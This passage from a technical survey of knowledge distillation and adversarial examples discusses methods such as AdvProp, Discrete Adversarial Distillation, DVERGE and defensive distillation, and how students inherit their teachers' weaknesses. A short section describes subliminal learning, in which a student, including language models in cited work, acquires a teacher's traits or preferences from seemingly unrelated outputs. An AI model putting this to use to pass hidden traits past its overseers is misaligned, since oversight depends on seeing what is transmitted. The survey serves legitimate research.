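In *Exploring Inconsistent Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection with Data Augmentation*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) explicitly aimed to transfer non-robust features. They argued that distillation on ordinary pictures mostly transfers the teacher's knowledge that agrees with human labels. They called the rest "inconsistent knowledge", which includes the teacher's response to patterns that people can't see, and cited Ilyas and colleagues for the idea that such patterns help a network to generalise.

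Their networks detect objects instead of classifying whole pictures. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. The usual quality measure is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as a number from 0 to 100, and mAP averages it over all classes. On COCO, the dataset used here, mAP also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. COCO has 80 classes, and Liang and colleagues trained on about 120,000 of its pictures and tested on 5,000.

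The adversarial part of their method has two stages. Before the student's training, they attack the teacher on the training pictures with DIFGSM, which takes several gradient steps and randomly resizes the picture along the way so that the perturbation transfers better to other networks. That is a sensible choice, since new networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. Liang and colleagues used five steps of 2 levels each, with a limit of 8 levels. During training, the student receives these perturbed pictures along with clean ones and learns to reproduce the teacher's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of activations from inside the network that records how strongly the network responds to a pattern at each position. For a perturbed picture $\hat{x}$, the extra loss is

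$$L_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x})=\sum_{i}\big\|F_i^{T}(\hat{x})-F_i^{S}(\hat{x})\big\|_2 ,$$

where $F_i^{T}$ and $F_i^{S}$ are the $i$-th feature maps of the teacher and the student. The true labels play no part in this term. If the attack makes the teacher miss a dog, the student should respond to the picture as the teacher does, even though the answer is wrong. The clean pictures contribute a detection loss with the true labels and an ordinary distillation loss. As in the method of Heo and colleagues, the extra training stops early, here after 16 of 24 epochs.

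The other part of the method concerns spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for large, smooth shapes. Liang and colleagues noticed that a detector relied more on fine detail to find small objects and more on broad shapes to find large ones. They therefore added random noise to some pictures dominated by small objects, and they cropped pictures that had no small objects.

They added the whole method to two existing ways of distilling detectors, FGD and MGD. FGD matches feature maps with separate weights for objects and background. MGD hides parts of the student's feature maps and trains the student to reconstruct the teacher's. In every pair, the teacher used a ResNeXt-101 as its backbone and the student used a smaller ResNet-50.

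| Student detector | Teacher | Student without distillation | FGD | FGD plus the method | MGD | MGD plus the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 41.0 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 47.3 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| RepPoints | 44.2 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 43.0 |

The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 mAP. Liang and colleagues suggested that RetinaNet gained little because its student had already caught up with the teacher. That can't explain the result for Mask R-CNN, whose student gained at most 0.3 points although it was still about five points behind its teacher.

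These figures combine the adversarial and frequency parts. Liang and colleagues also tested each part separately on RetinaNet, starting from FGD without data augmentation. They compared the parts with common augmentations such as Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, and copy-paste, which moves objects from one picture into another.

| Addition to FGD | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3 |
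| Noise for small objects | 40.3 |
| Cropping for large objects | 40.6 |
| Noise and cropping | 40.7 |
| Adversarial part alone | 40.6 |
| All three | 40.9 |
| Cutout | 40.6 |
| Copy-paste | 40.6 |
| Horizontal flips | 40.7 |
| All three, plus flips | 41.2 |

The adversarial part added 0.3 points on its own, as much as cutout or copy-paste and slightly less than flipping the images. It added 0.2 when combined with noise and cropping. The paper does not report variation between runs, so even the order of these results is uncertain. If non-robust features gave the student a special benefit, the gain would probably be larger than the gain from flipping.

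The frequency noise isn't a suitable control, because Liang and colleagues added it to only some of the pictures, and their student still learned from the true labels on those pictures. A better control, which they did not report, would add random noise of the same size as the perturbations and have the student copy the teacher's feature maps without labels.

They showed that the complete method makes the student more like its teacher. They scored the students on the test pictures, treating the teacher's confident predictions as the correct answers. The RetinaNet student scored 65.9 with FGD alone and 68.1 with the complete method. The student could have improved because it learned the teacher's fragile patterns, or simply because it saw more of the teacher's responses.

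### Adversarial examples without a teacher

A network can also gain accuracy from perturbations computed on itself. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called AdvProp. It uses the true labels and no teacher, so it shows how much perturbed pictures can help without distillation.

Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNets, a family of networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7, on ImageNet. A B3 trained only on perturbed images reached 78.2% accuracy on clean ones, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that much of the loss came from a mismatch between clean and perturbed images. To test this, they trained on perturbed images for 175 epochs and then finished on clean ones. The B3 came within 0.2 points of its accuracy under ordinary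 training, and a B7 exceeded its own by 0.3 points.

AdvProp deals with the mismatch in the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations by their mean and variance over the current batch, which keeps them in a stable range. If a batch contains both clean and perturbed pictures, the mean and variance describe the mixture and suit neither kind well. AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares everything else:

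1. Attack the network with PGD, using the extra normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean pictures through the main normalisation layers and the perturbed ones through the extra layers.
3. Add the two losses, both with the true labels, and update the weights.

The extra layers let perturbed pictures affect the shared weights during training without distorting the statistics the network uses for ordinary pictures. They are not needed after training.

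Larger networks gained more. On clean ImageNet pictures, networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy, while those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. B7's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. These figures are slightly inflated because Xie and colleagues tried several attack strengths and reported the best result for each network. Small networks benefited more on damaged pictures than on clean ones. On a test set with added noise, blur and similar faults, AdvProp lowered B0's average error score by 4.5 points and B7's by 6.5.

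Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, reimplemented the method on a ResNet-50 and raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The two papers share authors, so this isn't an independent replication. With five attack steps, each epoch needs seven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. When Mei and colleagues shortened the training to bring the total computation back down, accuracy fell to 66.8%. At full length, a single attack step worked better than five, reaching 77.5% with three times the computation of ordinary training, so stronger perturbations are not necessarily better for clean accuracy. Their faster version, which perturbs only a small share of the pictures and reuses gradients, reached 76.5% with no more computation than ordinary training.

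AdvProp helps clean accuracy least in the smallest networks. A small network may lack the capacity to learn from its own adversarial examples. If so, a teacher's outputs on perturbed images might help.

### Discrete Adversarial Distillation

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, tried this with a version of CLIP as the teacher. CLIP is a network trained on a huge collection of pictures with text, and it can classify pictures without specific training for the task. It was about as accurate on ImageNet (79.9%) as their largest student but far more accurate on unusual pictures, scoring 61.6% on a set of sketches of ImageNet objects and 87.7% on a set of renditions, such as artworks. Zhou and colleagues wanted small students to recognise such pictures without access to CLIP's training data.

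Their method, Discrete Adversarial Distillation, also uses VQGAN, an image generator that compresses a picture into a grid of codes, each from a fixed list of 16,384, and rebuilds the picture from them. The list is discrete, so the method's name refers to this step. Before training the student, they prepare extra pictures as follows:

1. Pass a training picture through VQGAN.
2. Perturb the result with one gradient step that raises CLIP's loss on the true label.
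3. Pass the perturbed picture through VQGAN again.
4. Keep it only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

The student then trains on each original picture $x$ and its altered version $x_d$ with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x),y\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x_d)\,\|\,p_S(x_d)\big),$$

where both KL terms use a temperature of 4. The attack targets the frozen teacher, so the altered pictures never go out of date and the researchers need to make them only once. Training costs about twice as much as ordinary training, compared with eleven times for adversarial training with ten attack steps.

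Despite its name, the method differs greatly from that of Liang and colleagues. The pictures it keeps no longer fool the teacher, so strictly speaking they aren't adversarial examples for it. Rebuilding a picture from a limited set of codes should also remove much of the faint pattern that the attack added, and the changes that survive are more likely to be in visible texture or shape. Non-robust features are therefore unlikely to explain any gain in the student's accuracy.

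The table compares plain distillation from CLIP with the full method. ViT-B/16 and ViT-S are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. ViT-B/16 is the larger of the two.

| Student | Training | Clean ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | No teacher | 79.9% | 29.2% | 39.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain distillation | 78.6% | 34.7% | 51.5% |
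| ViT-B/16 | Full method | 79.6% | 46.1% | 65.1% |
| ViT-S | No teacher | 77.8% | 25.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT-S | Plain distillation | 79.3% | 30.6% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | Full method | 73.8% | 35.8% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No teacher | 76.1% | 24.0% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain distillation | 77.8% | 32.3% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Full method | 75.7% | 35.8% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-34 | No teacher | 66.5% | 21.0% | 32.4% |
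| ResNet-34 | Plain distillation | 74.5% | 28.5% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-34 | Full method | 63.6% | 29.1% | 46.0% |

The gains on sketches and renditions are large for the ViT-B/16, but the smaller students' gains came with a loss of clean accuracy. Compared with plain distillation, the full method lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points for the ResNet-50, 5.5 for the ViT-S and 10.9 for the ResNet-34. The ResNet-34 also gained almost nothing on sketches. Its accuracy without a teacher looks unusually low, since plain distillation improved it by 8 points and no other student by more than 2. But the comparison between plain distillation and the full method does not depend on that figure.

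Zhou and colleagues attributed the loss of clean accuracy to the gap in capacity between teacher and student. They avoided this loss by also training the student on its own discretised adversarial examples. The ResNet-50 then matched plain distillation's clean accuracy of 77.8% and scored 33.3% on sketches and 47.7% on renditions. For clean accuracy alone, better distillation on ordinary pictures may help more. *Knowledge distillation* reports 82.8% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 after careful choices about how to distill, though its set-up differs too much for a direct comparison.

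### Where the gain on sketches comes from

Zhou and colleagues ran several comparisons on the ViT-B/16 that separate the effects of the extra pictures, the perturbation and the teacher's answers.

| Training of the ViT-B/16 | Clean ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures as ordinary augmentation, no teacher | 80.2% | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Teacher, with pictures passed through VQGAN but not perturbed | 80.9% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
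| Altered pictures, student matches the teacher's answer on the original | 80.1% | 38.6% | 55.6% |
| Full method | 79.6% | 46.1% | 65.1% |

Without the perturbation, the student did no better on sketches than with plain distillation (34.9% against 34.7%), so the gain there depends on the attack on CLIP and not just on the extra pictures. But on clean pictures, the student did best without the perturbation, at 80.9%, compared with 78.6% for plain distillation and 79.6% for the full method. For ordinary accuracy, more pictures with the teacher's answers seem to be enough here, and attacking the teacher slightly reduces the gain.

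The third row of the table uses the loss from *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, which trains the student to give the same answer on the altered picture as the teacher gives on the original. The full method instead uses the teacher's answer on the altered picture, which added 7.5 points on sketches and 9.5 on renditions. The teacher's response to the change therefore contains useful information that its answer on the original does not. This supports part of the argument for attacking teachers, though the evidence comes from changes that survive VQGAN, not from faint patterns.

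Zhou and colleagues explained the gain by the diversity of CLIP's training data. Their theory starts from a bound on the student's average loss $r$ on test pictures $P'$, given training pictures $P$:

$$r(P')\le r(P)+w(P',P).$$

Here $w$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. The bound is tighter when the training pictures are closer to the test pictures, and the researchers argue that attacking a teacher trained on varied data produces such pictures. Their main comparison between teachers limits how much two teachers' altered pictures can differ in their distance from the test set, but it doesn't prove that the teacher with more varied data produces the closer pictures.

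Results with other teachers suggest that CLIP is important. The attack made almost no difference when the teacher was a ViT-B that had trained only on ImageNet, with its own discretised adversarial examples. A ResNet-50 student trained with the full method scored 80.4% on clean pictures, 29.6% on sketches and 40.4% on renditions, compared with 80.0%, 29.4% and 40.9% for plain distillation from the same teacher. With a ResNet-34 student, the full method gave lower clean accuracy than plain distillation for all five teachers that Zhou and colleagues tried, and lower accuracy on sketches for four of them.

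The students were still easy to fool. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 students trained with the full method to 0.0%. The ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD did improve, from 1.0% to 12.6%.

### Later work on altered pictures

Some newer methods also search for pictures on which the teacher's response will be useful, but with robustness as the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes work that combines distillation with adversarial training. It treats as a separate category the use of adversarial methods to create substitute pictures when the teacher's training data are unavailable. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student learns from two altered versions of each picture. One is an adversarial example for the student. The other lies within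 the same perturbation limit, but the teacher's loss on it must be no higher than on the clean picture. This second picture serves a purpose similar to that of Zhou and colleagues' filter, because it gives the student a nearby example that the teacher handles well. The method improved robustness over other forms of adversarial distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

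## Weaknesses that small networks share with their teachers and with each other

Plain distillation on clean pictures can make a student err in the same way as its teacher, even without the perturbed pictures used in the last section. This matters most when an attacker has the teacher's weights but not the student's, as when an engineer distills a private student from a published network. An attacker with the student's weights doesn't need the teacher, since a student of an ordinary teacher usually has about 0% robust accuracy under direct attack.

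### Pictures built to fool the teacher

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, compared distilled students with independent ones, which had the same architecture but no teacher. They took 5,000 random ImageNet test images, altered each one with five small FGSM steps against the teacher, and kept the roughly 85% that changed the teacher's answer. They measured the fooling rate, the share of these altered images that also fooled each student.

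Some students learned to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 4, and others learned to match its activations in a middle layer, as in FitNets. The rest used contrastive representation distillation (CRD), which trains the student so that its activations for a picture resemble the teacher's for the same picture and differ from the teacher's for other pictures. The VGG networks in the table are an older family of convolutional networks. Like ResNets, they apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. ShuffleNet is a compact design for phones, like MobileNet.

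| Dataset | Network attacked | Student | Independent | Soft labels | FitNets | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (teacher) | ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 (teacher) | ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 (teacher) | VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (not the teacher) | VGG-11 | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
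| ImageNet | Vision transformer (teacher) | ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40-2 (teacher) | ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 (teacher) | VGG-8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 (teacher) | MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

Images built to fool a ResNet-50 also fooled an independent ResNet-18 in 44.2% of cases, and students distilled from that ResNet-50 in 48% to 52%. The difference is modest, but it appears for every convolutional teacher and every distillation method, and it is much larger for the ShuffleNet.

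To check whether distillation makes a network easier to fool in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG-11 students with pictures built to fool a ResNet-18 that had played no part in their training. Distillation raised the fooling rate by less than 2 points for these pictures, compared with 7 to 17 points for pictures built to fool the students' own teacher. The extra weakness is therefore mostly specific to the teacher, at least in the one pairing they tested this way.

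Higher accuracy doesn't explain the effect either. Ojha and colleagues also tested distillation settings that gave the ResNet-18 almost no gain in accuracy over one trained independently (69.2% to 70.1%, against 70.0%). The ResNet-50 teacher's adversarial examples still fooled the distilled students more often than the independent network. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a lack of accuracy gains that a student has learned nothing from its teacher.

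A vision transformer teacher raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about half a point, much like the convolutional teachers, but hardly changed the student's fooling rate. The transformer's adversarial examples also fooled independent ResNet-18s much less often than the convolutional teachers' examples did. The transformer may rely on fragile patterns that a ResNet-18 can't easily learn, which would fit the view of Engstrom and colleagues that only some architectures can learn a given non-robust feature. Similarly, when Ojha and colleagues distilled another transformer into a ResNet-18, the student's accuracy improved, but its internal activations did not come to resemble the teacher's.

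### Why soft labels could carry a weakness

Ojha and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier. Suppose a picture has $m$ values and the teacher computes the score $W_t^{\top}x+b_t$, whose sign gives the class. A student that learns from labels only has to get the sign right for each training picture, and many different boundaries do that. A distilled student has to match the score itself:

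$$W_s^{\top}x_i+b_s = W_t^{\top}x_i+b_t \quad\text{for every training picture } x_i .$$

The student has $m+1$ parameters, so $m+1$ sufficiently different pictures are enough to determine them all. For CIFAR-sized pictures, that would be 3,073 pictures. The student then has exactly the same decision boundary as the teacher, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

Deep networks can fit the same scores in many ways, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out in their dispute with Wallace, so the argument is only suggestive for them. But Ojha and colleagues found that students copied part of their teacher's decision boundary away from their own training data. They trained a teacher on plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it using only the plain digits. They measured how far two networks' predictions overlapped on flat slices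 through the space of pictures, where 1 means complete overlap. On slices through coloured digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for an independent student, 0.67 for one that matched soft labels and 0.80 for one that matched activations. On plain digits, it was above 0.9 for all three. Adversarial examples also lie slightly outside the ordinary data, so a student could plausibly copy the teacher's behaviour on them in the same way.

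This evidence doesn't show whether the student inherits a greater reliance on the non-robust features that the teacher uses or a quirk of the teacher that doesn't help classify real pictures. Attacking the teachers with Nakkiran's method, which leaves out patterns that other networks share, might distinguish these possibilities.

### How much distillation passes on

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, are more sceptical about how much a student learns from its teacher. They trained over 4,000 networks on images, sound and text and measured how closely each student's outputs on test data matched its teacher's. They compared distilled students with two controls. One trained without a teacher, and the other used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft labels with equal probabilities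 for all classes, which contain no information. They counted knowledge as passed on only if, on most of their measures, the student resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did.

Distillation transferred almost nothing from a ResNet-50 teacher to a ResNet-18 student on Tiny-ImageNet. The distilled student disagreed with the teacher on 49.7% of test pictures, compared with 49.8% for a student trained without a teacher. The student trained with uninformative soft labels was the most accurate, at 51.2% against about 50.4% for distillation. Distillation had more effect on ImageNet, where the distilled student disagreed with the teacher on 23.5% of pictures and the student without a teacher on 26.4%. It also improved accuracy there, to 70.3%, compared with 68.0% without a teacher and at most 68.4% with uninformative soft labels.

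The Tiny-ImageNet result depends on how the teacher was trained. The teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with an average loss of about 0.0014, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the correct class. Mason-Williams and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in most of their experiments, so this teacher's soft labels were nearly the same as the ordinary labels and gave the student little extra information.

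When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the Tiny-ImageNet teacher on randomly altered pictures, its accuracy on the training set fell to 84%, and much more passed from teacher to student. The student, also a ResNet-50 in this experiment, disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of test pictures, compared with 19.6% for a student without a teacher. Most of the new agreement was on pictures that the teacher got wrong. Agreement on those rose by about 12 points over the best control, far more than on pictures that the teacher got right. They found the same bias towards the teacher's errors with sound and text, wherever a substantial amount passed on.

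They traced the bias to the gradient of the distillation loss. For a wrong class $k$, at temperature 1, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_{S,k}-\alpha\,p_{T,k},$$

where $p_{S,k}$ and $p_{T,k}$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that class and $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat a 60% probability of "dog", the student gives it 20%, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. The gradient is $0.2-0.54=-0.34$, so the training step raises the student's score for "dog" even though the label says "cat". If the teacher had given "dog" no probability, the gradient would have been +0.2 and the step would have lowered the score.

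Part of the asymmetry may simply be due to different starting points. Two reasonably good classifiers already agree on most of the pictures that one of them gets right, because both give the correct answer. Agreement on errors starts much lower, so it has more room to rise. The student does come to share more of the teacher's mistakes, but this doesn't show that distillation transfers mistakes more readily than correct answers.

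A small student seems to absorb fewer of its teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the width of a text-predicting student from 10% to 100% of its teacher's. When training gave the most weight to the teacher, the gain in agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times from the narrowest student to the widest, while the gain in agreement on errors grew more than five times. Students can still learn a specific error almost fully. The same researchers trained a text-predicting teacher on a version of Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". On the test prompts, the teacher produced "tha" 454 times. Students that relied heavily on the teacher produced it 436 times on average, compared with 106 for students without a teacher.

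These findings can be reconciled with those of Ojha and colleagues. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared answers on ordinary pictures, not adversarial examples, and Ojha and colleagues also found only a small effect on ordinary pictures. With a VGG-19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, soft labels raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 75.6% to 77.2%, while the rate at which the teacher's adversarial examples fooled the student rose from 36.2% to 43.0%. Comparing answers on ordinary test pictures may therefore be a poor way to detect inherited weaknesses.

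### Learning digits from unrelated outputs

A more extreme case is the student, mentioned earlier, that learned to recognise digits from pure noise. The experiment comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a paper mostly about language models. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 different random seeds. It works like this:

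1. Create a small network with random weights and 13 outputs. Ten are for the digits, and three extra outputs have no assigned meaning.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, on labelled digits, using a loss that ignores the three extra outputs.
3. Start the student from the same random weights as the teacher, and train it only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.
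4. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student never saw a digit, a digit label or the teacher's digit outputs, but its accuracy averaged 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50%.

The knowledge passes through the hidden layers, which feed both the digit outputs and the extra outputs. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which also changes the extra outputs, even though nobody trained them. To match the changed outputs, a student has to change its own hidden layers, and it tends to change them in a similar way because it started from the same weights as the teacher.

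*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* proves this for a simplified case in which teacher and student each take a single training step. Let $L$ be the loss on a digit and $\nabla L$ its gradient with respect to the shared starting weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each extra output, for one noise image, changes with each weight. If the teacher's step has size $\eta_T$ and the student's has size $\eta$, the result amounts to

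$$\Delta L\;\approx\;-\,\eta\,\eta_T\,\big\|J\,\nabla L\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the student's digit loss. A squared length can't be negative, so for small steps the student's loss stays the same or falls. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ and $\nabla L$ differ from the teacher's, the expression is no longer a square, and the loss can rise or fall. The matrix $J$ has one row for each extra output, so adding more of these outputs can pass on more of what the teacher learned.

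Real training takes many steps, and the weights soon move away from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout the student's training, one for matching the extra outputs and one for classifying digits. The two gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average similarity was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the overlap causes the effect by accumulating over training.

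Perturbation learning doesn't need a shared starting point, since it also works between different architectures. This is probably because a faint pattern in a picture, together with a class label, can be useful to any network able to detect it, whereas the three extra outputs are meaningful only relative to one set of random weights. Shared starting weights can't explain the results of Ojha and colleagues either, at least where the student's architecture differed from its teacher's. Their ResNet-18 could not have started from a ResNet-50's weights, so it must have learned its teacher's weaknesses from how the teacher responded to real pictures.

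Students may need to share their teacher's initial weights only in experiments like the one with digits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that language models can acquire a teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated text even when they differ from the teacher in initial weights, size or architecture. Cloud and colleagues had not found this transfer between models with independent initial weights. The difference might arise because, in part of the newer work, the students matched the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of text. Those probabilities have the same meaning for both models, unlike the extra outputs of the digit network.

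### Training small networks to have different weaknesses

Small networks can share weaknesses even without a teacher, because networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn similar non-robust features. This is a problem for an ensemble, which classifies a picture by averaging the probabilities from several networks. If those networks have the same weaknesses, an attacker can compute a perturbation on a network outside the ensemble and fool them all at once.

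Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained ensembles of small ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 so that each member would have different weaknesses, using a method that works directly on non-robust features. Earlier methods had made the members differ in the probabilities they gave to wrong classes, or in the directions of their gradients, but this did little to stop attacks from transferring between members.

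It starts by extracting them from one member, $f_i$. Take a picture $x$ of a frog and a randomly chosen second picture $x_s$, say of a lorry. The method looks for a picture close to the lorry that produces nearly the same activations in $f_i$ as the frog does:

$$x'_{f_i^l}(x,x_s)=\arg\min_{z}\ \big\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $f_i^l$ stands for the activations in hidden layer $l$, and PGD finds the solution. Ilyas and colleagues used similar activation matching to build their robust set, but without the limit ε. The limit keeps the image looking like a lorry to a person, while $f_i$ should classify it as a frog.

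Such pictures directly test whether two members share a weakness. If another member, $f_j$, also classifies the picture as a frog, it must be using some of the same faint patterns. Yang and colleagues measured this by the loss of $f_j$ on the picture with the label "frog". They averaged the loss over many pairs of pictures, testing each of the two members on pictures made with the other. A high average loss means the two have different weaknesses.

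They could not simply train the members to maximise this loss, because it has no upper limit and training could diverge. Instead, they trained each member to classify the other members' extracted pictures correctly by their visible object. With $y_s$ for the label of the second picture, here "lorry", member $f_i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ne i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_{f_j^l}(x,x_s),\,y_s\big)\Big].$$

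The full procedure is:

1. Train every member on clean pictures until it has learned useful features.
2. At the start of each further epoch, pick a hidden layer at random.
3. For each batch of training pictures, draw a second batch at random and extract a set of pictures from every member.
4. Update each member once, using the pictures extracted from all the others and the labels of their visible objects.
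5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every batch, and return to step 2 for the next epoch.

Unlike the relabelling experiment, DVERGE labels each picture by its visible object, so the network learns to ignore the faint patterns instead of using them. But it only has to ignore the patterns that other members of the ensemble use. One member could still recognise frogs by a fragile texture while another relied on a different one.

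Adversarial training, by contrast, discourages every fragile pattern the network uses. Yang and colleagues argued that this is why it lowers accuracy on clean images more than their method, DVERGE, does. The two methods need about the same amount of computation, since both compute new perturbations throughout training.

Yang and colleagues reported that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members of an ensemble. The ensemble was also much more robust than those from earlier methods to attacks computed on other networks, with little loss of clean accuracy, and adding members made it more robust still. If its members do rely on different fragile patterns, CIFAR-10 must contain more of these patterns than one network needs. In that case, networks may learn similar patterns because ordinary training favours the same ones each time, even though the images contain others. The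 results of Ojha and colleagues suggest that distilling every member of such an ensemble from the same teacher would bring back some of the shared weakness.

DVERGE protects much less against direct attacks. Each member keeps its own fragile patterns, and an attacker with all the weights can compute one perturbation against the averaged output that reverses patterns in several members at once. To defend against this, Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to the DVERGE objective. They reported that the combination was robust to direct attack and had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone.

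## Adversarially Robust Distillation

A student that can inherit its teacher's weaknesses might also inherit its teacher's robustness. Goldblum and colleagues tested this in 2019 and developed a training method called Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). Later work on distilling robustness builds on it. An earlier defence also used distillation, but its teacher was an ordinary network, and it seemed to work only because the attacks of the time failed for numerical reasons.

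### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced that defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a network that was harder to fool, not a smaller one, so the student has the same architecture as the teacher:

1. Train the first network on ordinary labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature $T$ before the softmax.
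2. Record its soft labels for the training pictures, also at temperature $T$.
3. Train the second network on those soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to stay this insensitive after the temperature returned to 1, which would leave an attacker almost no gradient to use.

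They tested the defence with an attack that changes at most 112 pixel values per picture, each by a large amount. For 100 pictures from each dataset, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. At $T=100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

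### Why the defence failed

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the defence had mainly changed the scale of the logits. A network trained at temperature $T$ can still produce confident probabilities if it learns logits about $T$ times larger, and at temperature 1 the logits are no longer divided by $T$. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an undefended digit classifier and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. Logits that large make the gradient of the loss round to zero, as in the earlier cat example, so an attack can fail even though small perturbations would still change the answer. Researchers call this gradient masking.

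The original measurements fit this explanation. At $T=100$, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier, but they used 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. On handwritten digits, the modified attack reached its target class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had designed the changes for the distilled network, so the comparison slightly favours the attack on that network, but it shows no sign that distillation added protection.

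*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes three new attacks that succeeded every time against distilled networks on both datasets. On digits, the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature (−0.05), so a higher temperature had only made older attacks fail more often. An attacker could also fool the distilled digit classifier without using its gradients. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended classifier worked almost every time if they made that classifier very confident in the wrong answer.

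Rescaling the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Since stronger attacks always succeeded, this failure is weak evidence that the networks are robust.

### Robust teachers and clean pictures

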